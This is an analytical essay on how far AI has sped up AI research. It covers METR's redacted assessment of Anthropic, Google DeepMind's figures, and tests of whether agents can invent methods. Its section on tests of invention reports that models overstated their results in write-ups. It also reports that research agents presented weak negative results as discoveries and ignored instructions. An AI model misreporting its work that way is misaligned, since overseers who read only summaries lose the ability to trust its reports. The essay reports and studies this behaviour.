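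The test with a cutoff of 1700 has a different flaw, because a model might fail it for lack of later evidence, such as the anomaly in Mercury's orbit that general relativity explained. Patel uses the same anomaly in Dwarkesh Podcast's *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* to show how slowly science can settle a question. Astronomers explained a deviation in the path of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and found Neptune in 1846. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan doesn't exist, and the correct explanation came only in 1915. When the two planets were proposed, an automatic grader would have had no basis for rewarding one proposal over the other.

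In response to the charge about data, Patel says pretraining data has improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in any other field. His study with Han supports this for public datasets. It doesn't address Wu's objection as it applies to later training, where someone has to decide what good legal or medical work looks like. Patel had said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* that each new skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and grading rules.

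In August 2026, Greenblatt disputed the importance of those experts. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, he estimated that AI companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data, and guessed that they would have lost little without the last two doublings of expert-made data. Patel answered that oil is only 1.5% of GDP, but the economy would stop without it. He is right that something can be essential even if it is a small share of spending. Greenblatt proposed testing the importance of experts directly, by comparing today's training methods using very few experts with 2024's methods using a great many. Nobody has published such a comparison.

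Greenblatt also described how a company could train AI to do AI research. The company could give a model eight graphics chips and ask it to train a small network as well as possible, or plant a subtle bug in training code and see whether the model finds it. He considers such work easier to learn than mathematics in one respect, because partial progress is visible. A researcher trying to halve training time can see when it has fallen by a quarter, while a half-finished proof may be no closer to success.

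He thinks the hardest part to check is the choice of what to include in very large experiments, which a company can attempt only a few times. Patel's example was the idea of scaling laws, which proved useful only after a long series of investigations. AI as Normal Technology reported that agents failed to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. This also suggests that skill at graded tasks doesn't yet bring the judgement that open-ended research requires.

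The results of AI research could therefore be easy enough to check for AI to automate most of the work, even if the effect on other fields remained hard to check. Patel himself pointed out in August that an automated researcher can measure whether its successor trains small networks better, but not whether that successor could run a business for years. Greenblatt replied that companies could set aside some kinds of task as a test and try new models on real jobs for a few days. He added that AI could transform the world through research and engineering alone, even if it remained poor at politics. That may be true, but it is a narrower claim than Patel's forecast, which covers every field.

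### How long the missing data would delay AI

Forethought concluded that these bottlenecks would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. It concedes that they matter more before the explosion begins. There is plenty of data on programming but little on research taste, so companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of a researcher's job.

Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people wrote. If AI were doing the research and invented a new method, no such material would exist. AI would have to generate it while still much worse than people at learning from a few examples. It would also need better training data. Companies have improved their data by bringing it closer to the work of the best human experts. To improve it beyond that level, AI would have to produce work better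 than any existing example, by thinking for longer or by setting problems that are easier to check than to solve.

Forethought argues that these difficulties would be about equally large at every stage, so progress would still accelerate. Suppose three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 9.6 and 7.7 months, each 20% less than the one before. If data problems make each one 50% longer, they take 18, 14.4 and 11.5 months. But progress would slow down if the delays grew enough from one advance to the next. With delays of 50%, 100% and 200%, the three advances would take 18, 19.2 and 23 months. Delays could grow like this if AI's work became harder to check as it moved further beyond what people understand.

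Forethought would be surprised if the data problems more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion. The resulting AI would still need to learn most jobs. If 1,000 people in each occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience in each occupation to learn from. Many companies would refuse to share this data because it gives them an advantage over competitors, but Forethought expects AI companies to offer them large payments or exclusive models. It guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year.

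Reed expects many more setbacks. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained each step, the first attempt to train on the recordings would fail, and that such failures would add several years to the process.

If AI takes over AI research at the end of 2027 and data problems stretch a one-year explosion to two years, the explosion would last until the end of 2029. Adding Forethought's further year for learning most jobs takes the process to the end of 2030, so any of the delays that Reed expects would push it past that date.

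## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

Forecasts in which AI takes over AI research by the end of 2027 assume that its help will grow very quickly from today's level. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. METR based this estimate on what it called unprecedented access to the company. In October, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up. AI agents working alone have also done poorly when researchers asked them to invent something.

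### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic gave them scores for unreleased models, compute figures for different kinds of training, headcounts, counts of code changes and its spending on AI agents. It withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

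The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the later rate, scores rise nearly as much in one year as they previously did in two.

That result depends on models the public has never used. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with only the public models, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic itself estimated 1.7 in its technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR got a higher figure because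 it included newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Larger training runs could also explain the acceleration, but only if compute grew much faster than before, because steady growth would have kept progress at its old pace. Suppose training compute had been growing fourfold a year and producing half of all progress. To double the pace of progress with everything else unchanged, compute's contribution would have had to triple, which means 64-fold growth (4³) in one year. Even a 1.3-fold acceleration would have required about ninefold growth.

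METR had Anthropic's training compute figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Jared Kaplan disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which supports this conclusion.

METR is less sure how much of the acceleration is due to AI. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, and accounted for a smaller share in late 2025, when METR thinks other causes played a large role. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the speed-up from AI is about 1.7, the figure the AI Futures Project uses. If AI accounts for only half, the speed-up is about 1.5. These figures compare Anthropic with its own recent past, when its researchers already used AI to write code, so the gain over working without any AI would be larger.

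Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR saw some signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had removed material and which findings depended on it. Much of that material also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

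Markus Brinsa complains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the public got the conclusion without the evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, increasing the risks that METR worries about. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI speeds up research by an amount that is hard to determine precisely.

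His reply is a reasonable defence of secrecy, but outsiders still have to rely on METR's judgement for everything beyond the index. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is one reason to trust that judgement. Ryan Greenblatt, another close observer, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### How firm the doubling is

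The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it leaves out uncertainty about METR's method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analysis choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case 1.9 may be misleading. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison with other companies may be misleading.

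The period before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% faster than the one METR measured, the estimated acceleration drops from 1.9x to about 1.6x. Progress has sped up before for reasons unrelated to automated research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, and reasoning models seemed to be the cause.

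METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", which are easy to grade. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks than Epoch AI's. Anthropic's models could therefore have improved twice as fast at programming while improving at the old rate in other areas, such as legal negotiation.

Help from AI and growth in compute are not separate explanations for faster research, because the speedup from an AI assistant comes partly from the compute it runs on. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic also uses compute for experiments and for running the agents that help its researchers. Its revenue, which has been growing about tenfold a year according to Todd, pays for a great deal of both. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks AI companies run their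 own models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as the public does, though this is a loose guess.

METR saw no sign that compute for experiments, training compute, data or new algorithms would become a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months. But its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. The finding is also about a company whose supply of chips was growing fast, so it can't show what AI researchers would achieve if that supply stopped growing.

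### What the companies measure themselves

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found. In informal polls in October, those with access to the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and an employee's productivity gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

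METR had made similar complaints in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report. It criticised a staff survey for its sample size, coarse answer options and framing, and cited research in which people struggled to answer such questions accurately.

Code is easier to count. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had before AI. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive, from coding agents alone. The simplest such assumption is that research output is proportional to

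code^s × other work^(1−s)

Eight times as much code makes a researcher twice as productive if the importance of coding, s, is 1/3, and 2.8 times as productive if s is 1/2.

This formula lets extra code make up for a lack of other work, so it may overstate the speedup. If every idea instead needs a fixed amount of both, and researchers used to spend half their time coding, then they could test only twice as many ideas even if coding took no time. They would therefore need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase suggests either that researchers have found new uses for code or that much of the extra code is worth little. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

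Anthropic also reported in June that people now make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, according to The Decoder. Anthropic says Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach. But the percentage doesn't show who makes the most important decisions. A researcher might choose one new training method and leave AI to make the next fifty choices about how to test it. In November, McCandlish cited METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

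Anthropic's public estimates were more cautious than its private ones. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

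According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed their early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

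Most of the figures OpenAI has published measure how much its researchers use AI. The Decoder reports that they use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout development, from fixing training systems to running experiments, and that their output of tokens per person more than doubled with it. But OpenAI's earlier figures showed that token use can rise far faster than the number of experiments. OpenAI also says GPT-5.6 Sol helped carry out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, saving its researchers several weeks. However, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 81-page technical document doesn't mention this contribution.

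### Why most of the code can mean little extra speed

A hypothetical research project takes ten weeks. The researcher spends three weeks writing code, three choosing experiments and interpreting results, and four waiting for the experiments to run. If AI writes 90% of the code and cuts the coding time to half a week, the project takes seven and a half weeks, which makes it 1.33 times as fast. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the project would still take seven weeks.

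To double the pace, AI would have to help with the rest of the work. It might cut the time spent choosing and interpreting experiments from three weeks to a week and a half, and save a week of waiting by catching mistakes before the experiments start. The project would then take five weeks. The researcher could also start a second project while waiting for the first, but its experiments would need chips as well.

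In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

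Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI helps to build its successors, which is a much weaker claim than saying it builds them alone.

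The two statements can both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, researchers working without AI would now make slower progress than they did two years ago, so AI could supply a large part of this year's gains while only keeping overall progress at its old pace. Google DeepMind's position may also have changed between the report and the interview, but a remark in an interview is weaker evidence of acceleration than a measured trend.

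AI may have sped up research by different amounts at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, since they use different models and organise research differently. Part of the difference between their figures could also come from measurement, because they use different indices. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers together is consistent with Anthropic speeding up more than the rest. A figure from one company that uses AI unusually heavily is probably too high for forecasting the whole industry, but the fastest company matters most for forecasting when the first company will automate its research.

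### Tests of invention

AI can speed up research by assisting people, even if it can't invent much itself. Epoch AI tested invention directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

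Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, which would be a serious problem if a company let AI run its research and its staff read only the summaries. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They already had information about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

The AI company Prime Intellect also saw little invention when it had agents try to train a small language model faster. Agents in earlier experiments had struggled to come up with new ideas, perhaps because they focused too much on existing proposals, so the company cut off these agents' internet access. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the best solutions combined ingredients similar to published ones. Models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted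 noisy results.

Combining known ideas can still be valuable. Kirgis and colleagues cite a Prime Intellect experiment in which agents beat the human baseline on a task of this kind. Even the most enthusiastic reviewer of the transformer paper in 2017 found none of its techniques strikingly new. These experiments are evidence against the claim that AI already invents methods on its own, but they don't show that progress requires entirely new techniques.

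A training task also gives agents a clear number to improve, and Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test questions without one. Other groups have submitted AI-written papers to conferences, and reviewers have accepted some, but acceptance is a poor test. NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

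Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents investigate the main questions of two unpublished papers, one about personas and the other about TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data. The papers' authors rejected both attempts, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, credits for graphics chips and web access. They did all the engineering without human help.

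The agents understood the questions and proposed sensible directions, close to those the authors had taken. They failed because they tested these ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated themselves, decided that the ideas were wrong, and presented the weak negative results as discoveries.

The agents asked AI reviewers for feedback dozens of times, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The reviewers identified many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. They finished with hours to spare, and they ignored instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

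Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a tiny sample. The authors also knew that AI had written what they were grading, and may have preferred their own approach. But these biases are unlikely to explain the failures they found, since the papers broke basic rules and drew conclusions their evidence couldn't support.

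These failures help explain how AI can speed up research at Anthropic and still do badly when working alone. A researcher who saw the agents' first proposals could have told them to use a proper dataset and keep working for another week. With that advice, their engineering skill might have been very useful. The tests may also understate what Anthropic's AI could do by October, because all the models tested are older than the latest internal models in METR's assessment.

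### A speed-up and a self-sustaining loop

A company that doubles its pace hasn't necessarily started an intelligence explosion. Suppose its models gain 10 points on a capability index in the first year and 20 in the second, because AI has begun to help. The table shows three ways this could continue:

| Points gained | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time speed-up | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
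| Feedback that fades | 10 | 20 | 25 | 27.5 | 28.75 |
| Self-sustaining loop | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |

In the first case, AI makes coding faster and no similar gains remain. In the second, better AI speeds up research further, but each increase in pace is half the size of the last, so the pace never reaches 30 points a year. In the third, each year's AI is good enough to double the pace again. Even the first case shortens timelines a lot, because it permanently halves the time each later advance takes.

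METR's data on Anthropic end at about the second year of this table, where the three cases are identical. Estimates of the acceleration rose during the autumn, from at least 1.5 in the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 and then METR's 1.9, but this isn't good evidence that the acceleration was itself accelerating. The increase is well within METR's margin of error. All three estimates are also relative to the same slower past, and the later ones include more models.

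The share of work that still needs people is a better sign of what comes next. As long as a person has to choose each project's direction, faster agents give that person more to review, so the speed-up should level off. It could grow again if AI learned to make those choices well, but the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were weakest at this. According to Mowshowitz, Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's internal figures that AI will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over.

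To tell the three cases apart, METR would need to repeat its measurement after another year or so, preferably on work that is hard to grade as well as on well-specified tasks. If the pace had doubled again, it would be hard to argue that the speed-up was a one-time event. Another doubling would not by itself establish a software intelligence explosion, because Anthropic would also have added many more chips. METR would have to work out how much of the gain came from better AI researchers and how much came from running more of them and giving them more experiments.
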